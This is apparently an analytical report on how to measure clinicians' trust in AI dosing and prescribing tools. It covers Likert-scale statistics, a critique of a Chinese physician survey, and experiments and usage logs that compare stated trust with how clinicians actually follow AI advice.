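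Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked people in the United States and the UK to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, then move sliders along a line until the gaps between the numbers matched how they had understood the scale. The researchers scored the unevenness of each person's gaps from 0 (all gaps equal) to 1 (one gap takes up the whole scale). The average score was 0.17 among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, and about 36 percent said they wanted the gaps to be equal.

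On a five-point scale, a score of 0.17 could mean that the options really lie at 1, 2.3, 3, 3.7 and 5. Even this modest unevenness can reverse a close comparison. The table compares two clinics with 100 doctors each.

| Clinic | Answers | Average with equal steps | Average with uneven steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 "neutral", 20 "strongly agree" | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| South | 50 "neutral", 50 "agree" | 3.50 | 3.35 |

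Uneven spacing between answer options is less likely to reverse clear differences than small ones. Kaiser and Lepinteur reanalysed more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. They found that spacing as uneven as they had measured could reverse the direction of about a quarter of the estimates, but of almost none of the statistically significant main results. The relative sizes of effects were much less stable, which is a reason to doubt close rankings, such as the finding that Chinese pharmacists' intentions depend slightly more on usefulness (0.308) than on trust (0.252). The slider results come from members of the public using a numbered scale, and verbal options such as "somewhat agree" may be less evenly spaced.

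### The dispute over averages

Jamieson (2004), in *Likert scales*, a commentary in a medical education journal, argues against averaging ordinal answers. Jamieson quotes an earlier paper's line that the average of "fair" and "good" is not "fair-and-a-half". The commentary recommends reporting the median (the middle answer), the most common answer or the share choosing each option, and comparing groups with tests that do not require equal steps between answers.

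Carifio and Perla (2008), in *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales*, object that this view ignores the difference between one item and a scale made up of several. Adding up several items gives a score with many small steps, and they argue that such scores behave like ordinary measurements, particularly if the scale has at least eight related items. They also argue that researchers should only very rarely analyse a single item. The Jian questionnaire on trust in automation has 12 items, but the trust score in the Chinese pharmacist survey has only three, and many of the headline figures on clinicians' trust come from one item.

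Geoff Norman, a specialist in medical education research, defended averages more broadly in 2010. According to *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales*, he used real and simulated data to show that tests based on averages give answers close to the truth for Likert data, even when the data badly violate the tests' assumptions.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, reached the opposite conclusion. They demonstrated false alarms (finding a difference that does not exist), misses (overlooking one that does) and reversed effects, in which the group with the lower true average appears to have the higher one. Averaging several items did not reduce these problems, possibly because the items share the same flaw. If "strongly agree" covers everything from firm to absolute trust on every item, the combined score can't distinguish firm from absolute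 trust either. Cronbach's alpha would not reveal this flaw, because the items would still correlate with one another.

*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) reports that the dispute over summed scales continues, but that researchers largely agree single items are unsuitable for analyses that assume equal steps. Its review of 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction found that 319 of 527 tests on ordinal data still assumed equal steps. These included 61 uses of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is often considered safe for ordinal data. The test subtracts one of a person's two answers from the other before ranking the differences, and the subtraction assumes equal steps.

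### The ordered probit model

Liddell and Kruschke recommend a method that does not require equal steps. The ordered probit model assumes that each doctor has some amount of trust on a continuous scale that nobody can observe directly. Cut-points divide this scale into regions, one for each answer option, and the doctor chooses the option for the region that their trust falls in. The formula is:

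P(answer ≤ *k*) = Φ((τₖ − μ) / σ)

- P(answer ≤ *k*) is the share of doctors who choose option *k* or a lower one.
- τₖ is the cut-point between option *k* and the next one up, so five options have four cut-points.
- μ is the group's average trust.
- σ is the standard deviation of trust, which measures how widely the doctors' opinions spread.
- Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve (with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1) that lies below a value.

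Syiem and Velloso show how to calculate the cut-points from people's answers. If 10 percent of people choose option 1, the first cut-point is −1.28, because 10 percent of a standard bell curve lies below that value. If another 15 percent choose option 2, the second cut-point is −0.67, because 25 percent of the curve lies below it. In practice, software estimates the cut-points and the differences between groups at the same time.

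In the model, a top-two-box percentage can change while average trust stays the same. Suppose the cut-points are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and average trust is 0. Doctors agree or strongly agree if their trust is above 0.5, which is true of 30.9 percent of them when σ = 1 and 40.1 percent when σ = 2. If opinions of a program became more divided over a year, raising σ from 1 to 2, a journalist could report a nine-point rise in trust even though disagreement had also risen by nine points.

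The average answer stays at 3 in that example because the opinions and cut-points are symmetrical. The average becomes misleading when most doctors are on one side of the scale. The next table uses the same cut-points for four hospital departments.

| Department | Average trust (μ) | Spread (σ) | Average answer | Agree or strongly agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 1.0 | 1 | 3.93 | 69% | 31% |
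| Surgery | 1.0 | 2 | 3.67 | 60% | 40% |
| Psychiatry | 1.2 | 2 | 3.79 | 64% | 44% |
| Oncology | 1.4 | 2 | 3.91 | 67% | 48% |

Cardiology and surgery have equal average trust, but cardiology's average answer is higher, so the answers show a difference in trust that doesn't exist. Psychiatry has more trust than cardiology but a lower average answer, so the answers rank the two in the wrong order. Oncology has even more trust, but its average answer is nearly the same as cardiology's, so a survey would probably miss the difference. These errors occur because the scale stops at 5. Surgeons with very high trust can't answer any higher, while surgeons with little trust can still pull the average down.

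Experts disagree about tests based on averages partly because these tests may cope well with lopsided answers but still fail when one group's opinions are far more divided than another's. Carifio and Perla say the main test they defend is robust except when the spread of answers is extremely unequal between groups. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) advises researchers to check whether a test's assumptions are plausible instead of ruling out every test that a data type supposedly forbids.

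The ordered probit model assumes that trust follows a bell curve and that the groups share the same cut-points. Simpler versions also assume that every group has the same spread, so they could lead to the same mistakes about the four departments. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial on fitting ordinal models in R, a free statistics program.

### When an average is safe

To check whether one group is more favourable than another regardless of how the options are spaced, researchers can compare the share of each group that chose at least 2, at least 3, at least 4, and 5. If one group's share is never smaller and is larger at least once, that group has the higher average with any spacing. Statisticians call this pattern stochastic dominance.

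The two clinics fail this check. South has more doctors who answered 4 or higher (50 against 20), but North has more who answered 5 (20 against 0), so changing the spacing between answers could reverse their order. Cardiology and surgery also fail, because more cardiologists agree or strongly agree, but more surgeons strongly agree.

Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) argue in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* that researchers should make this check before comparing averages or medians. In their invented example, 100 Marines and 100 students report how often they feel sad. The students have the higher average, at 3.62 against 2.75. But more Marines than students are always sad (30 against 20), and more are never sad (40 against 5). Neither group is consistently sadder, and replacing the average with a rank-based test would not reveal that.

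In a single-item survey, an average is a reasonable way to compare two groups if one dominates the other. On a summed scale, comparing averages is safest when the groups have a similar spread and few people score near the top or bottom. Publishing the percentage for each of the five options lets readers check for dominance, which they can't do from an average or top-two-box percentage alone.

### The neutral midpoint

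A "neutral" answer scores 3, halfway between trust and distrust, but the interview with the Jordanian family doctor suggested that someone who does not know the tool can also give this answer.

Counting doctors who have no opinion as neutral can lower the percentage who trust a program. Suppose 45 of 100 doctors agree that they trust the program, 30 are neutral and 25 disagree. If 20 of the neutral doctors have no opinion because they do not know the program, leaving them out raises the share who trust it from 45 percent to 56 percent (45 of 80). A separate option such as "I do not know this program" would identify these doctors. Removing the middle option would not help, since they would have to invent an opinion.

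### People who use the scale differently

Two doctors with the same amount of trust may answer differently because one says "agree" more readily. In the ordered probit model, that doctor has lower cut-points. With average trust at 0 and σ at 1, a cut-point of 0.5 between "neutral" and "agree" gives 30.9 percent agreement, and a cut-point of 0 gives 50 percent. The formula depends on the difference between τₖ and μ, so lowering every cut-point by half a unit has exactly the same effect on the answers as raising everyone's trust by half a unit, and researchers cannot distinguish the two by analyzing that one question.

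This is a particular problem for comparisons between countries, where translation and politeness norms can both shift the cut-points. Kaiser and Lepinteur found similar unevenness in the United States (0.18) and the UK (0.17), and characteristics such as age and education explained very little of the variation between people. But they fixed the two ends of the scale for everyone, so they could not test whether one person's 10 means more satisfaction than another's.

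Anchoring vignettes are a possible remedy. These are short descriptions of invented people, whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. Unlike the patient cases in other experiments, they do not ask for a treatment decision. A survey about a dosing program could describe three doctors, and two physicians might rate them like this:

| Who is rated | Physician in Tianjin | Physician in Chicago |
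|---|---|---|
| Dr. A, who checks every dose the program suggests | 2 | 1 |
| Dr. B, who checks only doses for patients with kidney disease | 4 | 3 |
| Dr. C, who never checks | 5 | 5 |
| The physician's own trust | 4 | 3 |

The physician in Tianjin seems to trust the program more, but both physicians rate themselves the same as they rate Dr. B. Researchers can replace the raw answers with each person's position relative to the three doctors, which gives the two physicians the same score.

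The method works only if respondents apply the same standard to themselves as to the invented doctors and all understand the descriptions the same way. The second condition could fail if pharmacists recheck every dose in Tianjin but not in Chicago, because Dr. C would then seem less trusting in Tianjin. The vignettes also add three questions for each construct, which is a lot for a five-minute survey.

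Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler approach in their survey of Chinese physicians, adding an explanation to each option on the agreement scales. For the question about experience with medical AI, "strongly agree" meant that the physician was good at using it and "constantly and actively" learned new skills. The explanation makes the option more precise, but it combines skill with eagerness to learn, so an expert user who has stopped taking courses has to choose a lower option.

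### Sorting physicians into optimists and pragmatists

Zhang and colleagues divided the Chinese physicians into two "psychological profile-types", the optimists mentioned earlier, who made up 50.1 percent, and the pragmatists, who made up the rest. The team had expected to find distinct types. Before the survey began, Shen and colleagues wrote in the protocol that physicians might divide into "optimists and pessimists".

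The team first turned the answers to 22 of the 32 questions into numbers. They scored agreement from 1 to 5 and readiness to use drug-prescribing AI from 1 ("never") to 6 (within a year). Where physicians could choose up to three options in order of priority, their first choice scored 3, the second 2, the third 1, and any option they left out 0. This coding treats the difference between omitting an option and ranking it third as equal to the difference between ranking it third and ranking it second. In the protocol, the team had also planned to score every chosen option 1 and the rest 0, but the paper describes only the ranked scoring.

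The team then measured how similar each pair of physicians was by correlating their answers, because some people avoid the ends of a scale. For example, answers of 5, 3, 5, 1 and the more moderate 4, 3, 4, 2 correlate perfectly, so the method treats the two physicians as identical. However, it would also treat 5, 4, 5, 4 and 2, 1, 2, 1 as identical, although the first physician agrees with everything and the second with nothing. The survey's mixture of questions weakens both effects. Someone who avoids extreme answers on agreement scales still has to rank a first choice, so the correlation only partly corrects for moderate answering. It also still picks up some differences in overall agreement.

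The software then started with each physician in a separate group and repeatedly merged the two closest groups. It measured the distance between two groups by their two least similar members, a rule called complete linkage. A few physicians with unusual answers can therefore determine which large groups merge near the end. The method produces two groups whenever researchers stop at two, whether or not the physicians fall into two natural types. The paper does not compare the two-group result with three or four groups.

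To test the grouping, Zhang and colleagues repeated it 1,000 times on resampled data, a method called bootstrapping. Each time, the software drew 2,708 physicians at random from the original 2,708, with repeats allowed, so each sample included about 63 percent of them. The share of optimists averaged 64.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points.

The share of optimists is extremely unstable across resamples. If every physician had a fixed type, resampling would change the share by only about one percentage point, because a sample of 2,708 people gives a precise percentage. The actual variation was about 17 times as large, so most of it must come from physicians switching groups when the sample changes. In a resample with 64.5 percent optimists, at least one physician in seven must have a different label than in the full analysis.

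The method could have produced many other splits, so the 50.1 percent figure does not show that half of Chinese physicians are optimists. The 64.5 percent figure is not a better estimate, because it averages over groupings that may have little in common. A more useful test would report how often two physicians from the same group stayed together across the resamples.

The group names are also questionable. "Optimist" suggests that the groups differ mainly in how much they expect from AI, but some of their largest differences are about what hospitals should work on.

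| Answer | Optimists | Pragmatists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will be ready to use drug-prescribing AI within five years | 81.5% | 74.8% | 6.7 points |
| AI will eventually transform healthcare | 79.7% | 64.4% | 15.3 points |
| After adopting the AI, hospitals should focus on treating more patients | 66.9% | 25.0% | 41.9 points |

Nearly two-thirds of the pragmatists expect AI to transform healthcare, and three-quarters expect to be ready for it within five years, so many of them could fairly be called optimists. They may have been grouped as pragmatists partly because only seven of the scores come from the five statements about AI's future and the two readiness forecasts. Most of the other scores record which options physicians chose about software, hospitals and government policy.

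### Whether experience with AI causes optimism

Zhang and colleagues found that physicians who agreed or strongly agreed that they were good at using medical AI were more likely to be optimists, with an odds ratio of 2.98. Without adjusting for age, rank and other characteristics, that corresponds to roughly two-thirds of these physicians being optimists, compared with about 40 percent of the rest. Zhang and colleagues conclude in the abstract that differences in optimism are "caused by disparity in prior exposure to medical AI", and they recommend teaching AI practice in all medical schools.

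Such a link could come from how physicians answer surveys, even if experience had no effect. The question about experience and the five about AI's future used the same agreement scale and came one after another. Physicians who tend to agree with statements regardless of content, a habit known as acquiescence, would rate themselves as experienced and AI as promising. Researchers call this common-method bias, meaning that two measures are related partly because they share a format, an occasion or a respondent's mood.

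The effect can be large. Imagine 1,000 physicians, 200 of whom agree with any statement. Among the other 800, a quarter say they are experienced and half are optimistic, with no connection between the two. The combined results would be:

| | Optimistic | Not optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Says they are experienced | 300 | 100 |
| Does not | 300 | 300 |

The odds of optimism are 3 to 1 among those who claim experience and 1 to 1 among the rest. This gives an odds ratio of 3.0, almost the same as in the Chinese survey. With 100 habitual agreers instead of 200, the odds ratio would still be 1.9.

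The habit of agreeing probably had a weaker effect in the real survey, because the team defined optimists by their answers to many questions, most of which did not ask for agreement. Nobody knows how many of the physicians had this habit. The team could test whether self-rated experience also predicts answers in other formats, such as the number of years until a physician expects to be ready. A strong link with those answers would be harder to explain by a habit of agreeing, although a wish to appear modern could still influence both answers.

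Even a real link might arise because physicians who expect AI to be useful have more reason to try it, or because those who enjoy new technology both use it more and expect more from it. The way the paper measures what it calls "exposure" makes these explanations especially likely. Although 85.3 percent of the physicians had used medical AI, only the 38.7 percent who considered themselves good at it counted as experienced. The strongest answer also required constantly learning new AI skills, which is a sign of enthusiasm.

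The team used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference in optimism between men and women passes through experience with AI. Men were 9.2 percentage points more likely to be optimists, and the analysis attributed 2.5 of those points to their higher self-rated experience. This does not settle whether experience leads to optimism, because the calculation assumes that experience comes first and that no unmeasured trait, such as general enthusiasm for technology, affects both.

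Resampling can't test these assumptions. The path through experience was statistically significant in 98.3 percent of the 1,000 resamples, which suggests that the association does not depend on a few physicians. But an association due to enthusiasm or a response habit would be significant just as often, because each resample is drawn from the same people's answers.

The paper also concludes that sex is not a robust direct cause of optimism, because the part of the sex difference that did not pass through experience was not statistically significant in a third of the resamples. In the full sample, that part was about 6.7 points, more than twice as large as the part that did pass through experience. Missing significance in some resamples makes the direct effect uncertain but does not show that it is zero.

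The data show only that physicians who rated themselves as skilled with medical AI were more often in the group the researchers called optimists. To find out whether experience changes opinions, hospitals could give a random half of their physicians AI training now and the other half the same training six months later. Before the second half started, researchers would compare the two groups' opinions and measure how much each physician had used AI from software logs instead of self-ratings.

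## Whether stated trust predicts what prescribers do

A hospital that asks its doctors whether they trust an AI dosing program usually wants to know how they will use it. The answers help only if doctors who report more trust also rely more on the advice. Checking this requires a rating and a decision from the same person, and the large surveys collected only ratings. A few experiments collected both, mostly from small groups of doctors treating invented or simulated patients. Few of these experiments used the word "trust", and most asked instead about attitudes to AI in general or how useful the advice was.

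### Attitudes to AI and doses in intensive care

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but often disagree about the doses. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors chose hourly doses of both for patients drawn from hospital records.

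After four practice cases, each doctor treated 12 patients. For some patients, the doctor saw only the medical data. For others, the doctor also saw the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, a dose suggested by an AI, or the AI's dose with an explanation. The explanation listed the five measurements that best accounted for how the AI had classified the patient.

The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed. Their fluid doses differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those of doctors who saw the same patient without advice. The measure ignores whether the dose went up or down, so part of that difference is ordinary variation between groups of doctors, but the effect was statistically significant. When the advice came with an explanation, the difference was about the same, at 85 millilitres an hour.

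Before the cases, the doctors rated their agreement with four statements about AI, and the team combined the ratings into one attitude score. Doctors with more favourable attitudes stayed slightly closer to the AI's doses, but the relationship was not statistically significant for either drug type. The correlation between the score and distance from the AI's dose was −0.078 for fluids and −0.074 for vasopressors, so attitude accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in either. The abstract's conclusion that there was no correlation is a little too strong, because both results were in the expected direction and the study could easily have missed a weak link.

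The distance between a doctor's dose and the AI's is also an imperfect measure of reliance. If the AI suggests 200 millilitres, a doctor who moves from 50 to 150 because of the advice has relied on it more than one who would have chosen 200 anyway, but counts as less adherent.

Ratings of the explanations were no better at predicting what doctors did. Doctors who found the explanations useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than doctors who found them useless. As a group, the doctors also said they were unlikely to use such a system, with average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of 2.55 among doctors in training and 2.16 among senior doctors. Yet the advice had just changed these same doctors' prescriptions, an influence that their answers alone would not have suggested.

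### Wrong advice about antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician made five choices without help and 12 with advice that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the advice themselves and made the top recommendation wrong in four of the 12 cases.

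Five specialists had scored 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). The clinicians' averages were:

| | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the chosen drug (0 to 1) | 0.357 | 0.384 | 0.299 |
| Confidence in the choice (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.65 | 3.62 |
| Usefulness of the advice (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.52 | 3.40 |

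Clinicians made worse choices with wrong advice than with no advice, but they rated wrong advice almost as useful as correct advice and felt about as confident with either. Choice quality and usefulness were measured in different units, so the differences are compared here in standard deviations. Choice quality was 0.24 standard deviations lower with wrong advice than with correct advice, and the usefulness rating was 0.11 lower.

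The generous ratings are partly understandable. The screen showed five drugs with the top one highlighted, and the researchers changed only that one in the wrong-advice cases. The other four were still reasonable, so a clinician could have rejected the highlighted drug but found the list useful.

That excuse is weaker for one type of explanation. When wrong advice came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly led to it, the average score fell to 0.262, the lowest in the study. Yet clinicians rated this version's usefulness at 3.48, the highest for any wrong advice. The differences in usefulness ratings between explanations were small enough to be due to chance, but nothing in the ratings indicated that this version did the most harm.

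### Clinicians who praised the advice and ignored it

Clinicians who said they were "extremely familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug in only 5 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for those who were "not at all familiar". Yet the more familiar clinicians were with machine learning, the more useful they rated the advice (a correlation of 0.32). They were also more confident in their choices, even though those choices were worse.

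This suggests that higher usefulness ratings can accompany lower reliance, but some participants may have been careless or not clinicians. Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants over two days in August 2019 through social media and word of mouth, and gave each a 20-dollar gift card. They excluded people who reported less than a year of experience prescribing antidepressants or gave no specialty, but they describe no check of medical licences.

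A person who wanted only the gift card might claim to be an expert, give high ratings and pick drugs at random. Picking at random from 24 antidepressants would match the advice about 4 percent of the time, which is suspiciously close to the observed 5 percent. Real clinicians should have done better even if they never looked at the advice, because two-thirds of the recommended drugs were the specialists' top choice. A surprising 44 percent of the sample also called themselves very or extremely familiar with machine learning in 2019.

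To explain the whole pattern, though, careless respondents would have to make up most of the 45 people who said they were extremely familiar. If the genuine clinicians in that group matched the advice 34 percent of the time, about 44 of the 45 people would have to have picked at random to bring the group's rate down to 5 percent. If the genuine clinicians matched it only 10 percent of the time, about 39 would have to have picked at random.

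A more charitable explanation is that clinicians who understood machine learning used the whole list and often chose the second or third drug. They would then have found the advice useful without choosing the highlighted drug. This fits the ratings well but doesn't readily explain why their choices were worse.

The five cases without advice could help explain the self-described experts' poor results. If they also chose badly there, the way they treated the AI was not the cause. Completion times would help too, since someone who finishes 17 cases in four minutes has probably not read them. Until someone does these checks, the 5 percent figure is weak evidence that knowledge of machine learning makes clinicians sceptical.

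The evidence that wrong advice did harm is stronger. Every participant saw both correct and wrong advice, and people who pick at random do equally badly with either, so including them would have made the harm look smaller than it is. If a fifth of the sample had picked at random, the drop of 0.058 from no advice to wrong advice would be about 0.073 among the rest.

### Physicians at a simulated bedside

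Online cases give physicians the patient's numbers but little else about the hospital, so the Imperial College London team behind the first dosing experiment ran a more realistic one, with a mannequin, working monitors, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians treated six simulated sepsis patients in this setting. They chose doses before and after seeing advice they believed came from an AI. The advised doses were safe for four patients and dangerously high or low for the other two.

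The physicians rated how far they agreed with each recommendation, then said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give that dose automatically. Clinicians have this veto under conditional autonomy. The team asked both questions because a doctor can disagree with a dose without considering it dangerous, and would then rate it low but not veto it.

Physicians stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The abstract compares 92 percent with 29 percent, but only the higher figure includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion. Physicians changed at least one dose in 46 percent of cases after seeing the advice. When the nurse argued for allowing an unsafe dose, two of the 38 gave in, both junior.

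Previous experience with AI had no detectable effect on these outcomes, but only about eight of the physicians had such experience. The study would have had a good chance of finding a difference only if the experienced physicians had stopped fewer than half of the unsafe doses while the others stopped 83 percent.

The physicians also wore eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used the recordings to check whether physicians looked longer at the explanations they rated as more useful. They found no correlation for any of the four types of explanation.

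One type showed three past patients who had strongly influenced the AI's training. Physicians rated it by far the least useful, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, but it drew the most attention for its size on the screen. They may have looked at it longer because they found it confusing, so attention doesn't necessarily indicate approval.

Nineteen physicians are too few to show that ratings and attention are unrelated. In a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed 0.46 to be statistically significant. The true correlation would have to be about 0.6 for the study to have a good chance of detecting it, and few attitudes predict behaviour that well.

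### Following part of the advice

Some of the apparent gap between ratings and behaviour may come from counting behaviour too crudely. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four sepsis patients, three of them with advice from a version of the same dosing AI. The researchers chose cases in which the AI disagreed with what most doctors had done.

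This result appears similar to the Imperial team's. Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it explained how it had classified the patient than when it gave only a recommendation. But they chose the same treatment as the AI about 42 percent of the time with or without an explanation, compared with 33 percent when they saw no advice. All of them saw the version without an explanation first, so they may also have rated the AI higher later because they had become used to it.

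In the recordings, seven clinicians ignored the AI in every decision. Three either followed it fully or overruled it, depending on the case, and two accepted at least part of the advice every time. The remaining 12 "negotiated", taking some parts of a recommendation and rejecting or postponing others. One agreed with giving both fluids and a vasopressor but would have started with the fluids and added the drug within a couple of hours if needed. Another was happy to give fluids but said the AI's tiny dose was "like sprinkling water on her". A yes-or-no count of agreement would record both clinicians as rejecting the advice.

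The negotiators rated the AI's usefulness at 4.6 out of 7 on average, against 2.8 for everyone else. Usefulness ratings may therefore predict whether clinicians engage with advice, even if they do not predict whether clinicians adopt all of it. However, the groups are very small, and the researchers formed them from the same sessions in which the clinicians gave their ratings.

### Experiments published in 2026

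The dosing and antidepressant experiments used advice that simple models generated or researchers made up. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest as evidence about AI, because a doctor in 2026 can ask a chatbot follow-up questions and check its citations, but newer studies have not yet replaced them.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, come closest to testing whether stated trust predicts what prescribers do. They showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases, each with a diagnosis and a recommendation written by GPT-4, which was already an old model when the experiment ran in 2025. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it before learning whether it was right.

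Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, and accepted them less often (50 percent versus 84 percent). Ratings matched decisions more closely than in the Imperial team's study, possibly because participants rated a specific recommendation instead of AI in general. But they decided and gave their ratings on the same screen, and one of the three trust items was how likely they were to act on the recommendation. Someone who had just clicked "accept" would naturally rate that item highly.

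General trust in AI, measured at the start, had no clear link with trust in the individual recommendations. Intention to use AI did, with each extra point on its five-point scale associated with about 0.4 points more trust. The two attitudes probably overlap, so including both in one statistical model may have hidden some of the effect of general trust. Choudhury and colleagues did not test whether participants who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to accept it, although they collected the data to do so. They also recruited through a paid online panel without verifying credentials, which raises the same doubts as the gift cards did.

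*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) has a better sample, 420 family doctors and internists contacted from a national register in 2023 and early 2024. The physicians read about an invented tool, MedAssist, and were randomly assigned to a version that helped decide either whether to prescribe an antidepressant or whether to refer a patient for an attention-deficit assessment. The prescribing group trusted the tool slightly less and reported relying more on their own examination, so trust and reported reliance went together.

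Physicians who already knew or used AI were more likely than others to say that MedAssist had contributed to their decision, but they did not trust it more. These results were exploratory, and the team measured "reliance" with another rating. Physicians who say that a tool contributed to their decision may have made the same choice without it.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), which includes Google's recent models, compares the plans that primary care physicians wrote before and after help from an AI. It covers 200 scenarios and separates changes in treatment from changes in diagnosis and testing. Adding one question about trust before each scenario would make this design the missing replication. Researchers could then see whether physicians who trusted the AI more changed more of their prescriptions.

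### How much random error could hide

Before concluding that trust surveys are useless, it is worth asking how strong a correlation these experiments could have found. Random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation. The formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the behaviour)

Reliability runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no random error). If trust and reliance truly correlate at 0.3 and researchers measure each with a reliability of 0.5, they will observe a correlation of 0.3 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.15. A single survey item answered in a hurry could easily have a reliability that low.

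In the first dosing experiment, the measure of behaviour was probably much noisier than the survey. A single component accounted for 69 percent of the variation in the four attitude items, which implies a reliability of about 0.85. The reported p-values fit an analysis of about 516 separate decisions, six per doctor. One dose for one patient is weak evidence of how a doctor generally treats AI advice, because its distance from the AI's dose also depends on the patient, how unusual the advice is and the doctor's normal practice.

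Nagendran and colleagues do not report how consistent each doctor was from case to case, so the table tries three possibilities for fluids. The last column uses 0.16, roughly the strongest correlation compatible with the data once sampling error is included. (Minus signs are left out, so higher numbers mean that favourable doctors followed the AI more.)

| Reliability of one dosing decision | True correlation if the observed 0.078 is exact | True correlation if it should have been 0.16 |
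|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The experiment therefore does not rule out a moderate link between doctors' attitudes toward AI and their general tendency to follow it. Even a true correlation of 0.3 would be of limited use for predicting what an individual doctor does. Of 100 doctors with above-average trust, about 60 would also follow the AI more than average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

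Attenuation cannot explain why, in the antidepressant study, the clinicians who rated the advice most useful matched it least. Measurement noise weakens a correlation but does not systematically reverse it.

Observing each doctor more often is better than correcting for noise afterwards. If one decision has a reliability of 0.10, the average of 30 decisions has a reliability of about 0.77. Few doctors would complete 30 invented cases, but a hospital's prescribing software quickly records 30 real ones.

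### Opening a tool and following its advice

In most of these experiments, the advice appeared on the screen without the doctor asking for it, whereas in practice a doctor with a chatbot first has to decide whether to ask. Doctors' attitudes may have more influence on that decision than on how they use the advice.

Suppose two doctors each see 100 patients who need a starting dose of amlodipine. One trusts the hospital's dosing program and the other does not, but both follow 60 percent of the suggestions they read.

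| | Trusting doctor | Sceptical doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Patients for whom the doctor opens the program | 80 | 20 |
| Suggestions followed | 48 | 12 |
| Suggestions followed if all 100 appear automatically | 60 | 60 |

In everyday practice, the doctor who trusts the tool follows four times as many of its suggestions as the other doctor. If an experiment showed both doctors every suggestion, they would follow the same number, and trust would seem irrelevant.

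This argument is plausible, but most of the evidence for it, such as the computer logs in the UTAUT study, comes from other kinds of software. Researchers studying clinical AI have usually measured only whether clinicians intend to use a tool, not whether they go on to use it. Physicians evidently can want to try a tool that they do not particularly trust. In *Physicians’ acceptance of large language model–based clinical decision support tools*, a survey in gynaecologic oncology, the median answer was 7 for intending to test such a tool and 6 for intending to use it regularly, but only 4 for trusting its recommendations in general.

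Prescribers can also fail to act on their intentions for reasons unrelated to their attitudes. A trust survey would not have predicted the Dutch complaints about entering patients' details by hand, but a usage log could have recorded people giving up halfway through the form.

### What clinicians ask OpenEvidence

The largest set of logs so far comes from OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers clinical questions with citations from the medical literature. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an analysis of about 270 million questions that 950,000 US clinicians asked between January 2024 and June 2026. The number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265.

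Changes in attitude can't account for growth on that scale, since physicians' opinions of AI improved only slightly in the American Medical Association's surveys over the same period. The much bigger change was that a convenient product became widely available. Almost nobody had tried the tool in early 2024, so a survey at that time could hardly have predicted who would use it.

The logs also show physicians asking about treatment, a use that surveys had largely missed. The American Medical Association's chart of AI uses, for example, left out choosing a drug. About a third of physicians' questions were about treatment and management, and fewer than one in seven were about diagnosis, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Some of the treatment questions must be about surgery or other care, but many are presumably about which drug to give and how much.

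Many of these questions were about topics outside the clinician's own field, from 35 percent in the lowest specialty to 88 percent in emergency medicine. A survey question like "Do you trust AI advice?" doesn't distinguish a cardiologist asking about blood pressure from one asking about a skin rash. The cardiologist has more reason to ask about the rash but is less able to spot a wrong answer.

Worry about AI does not seem to keep physicians from using it. Physicians within ten years of graduation used OpenEvidence most relative to their numbers, although early-career physicians also worry more than average about losing skills. AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* reports that about 40 percent of physicians are equally excited and concerned about AI. However, these are group-level figures, so the early-career physicians who worry may not be the ones who use OpenEvidence.

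The French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026) reports that about 90 percent of the tool's users return from one month to the next. That suggests they find the answers useful, but it doesn't show whether they follow them. A doctor may ask about a dose of amlodipine, disagree with the answer, and ask another question the next day. The analysis did not measure whether answers were correct or whether they changed prescriptions. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the journal's publisher licenses content to the company. However, a count of questions leaves less room for bias than a judgement of quality would.

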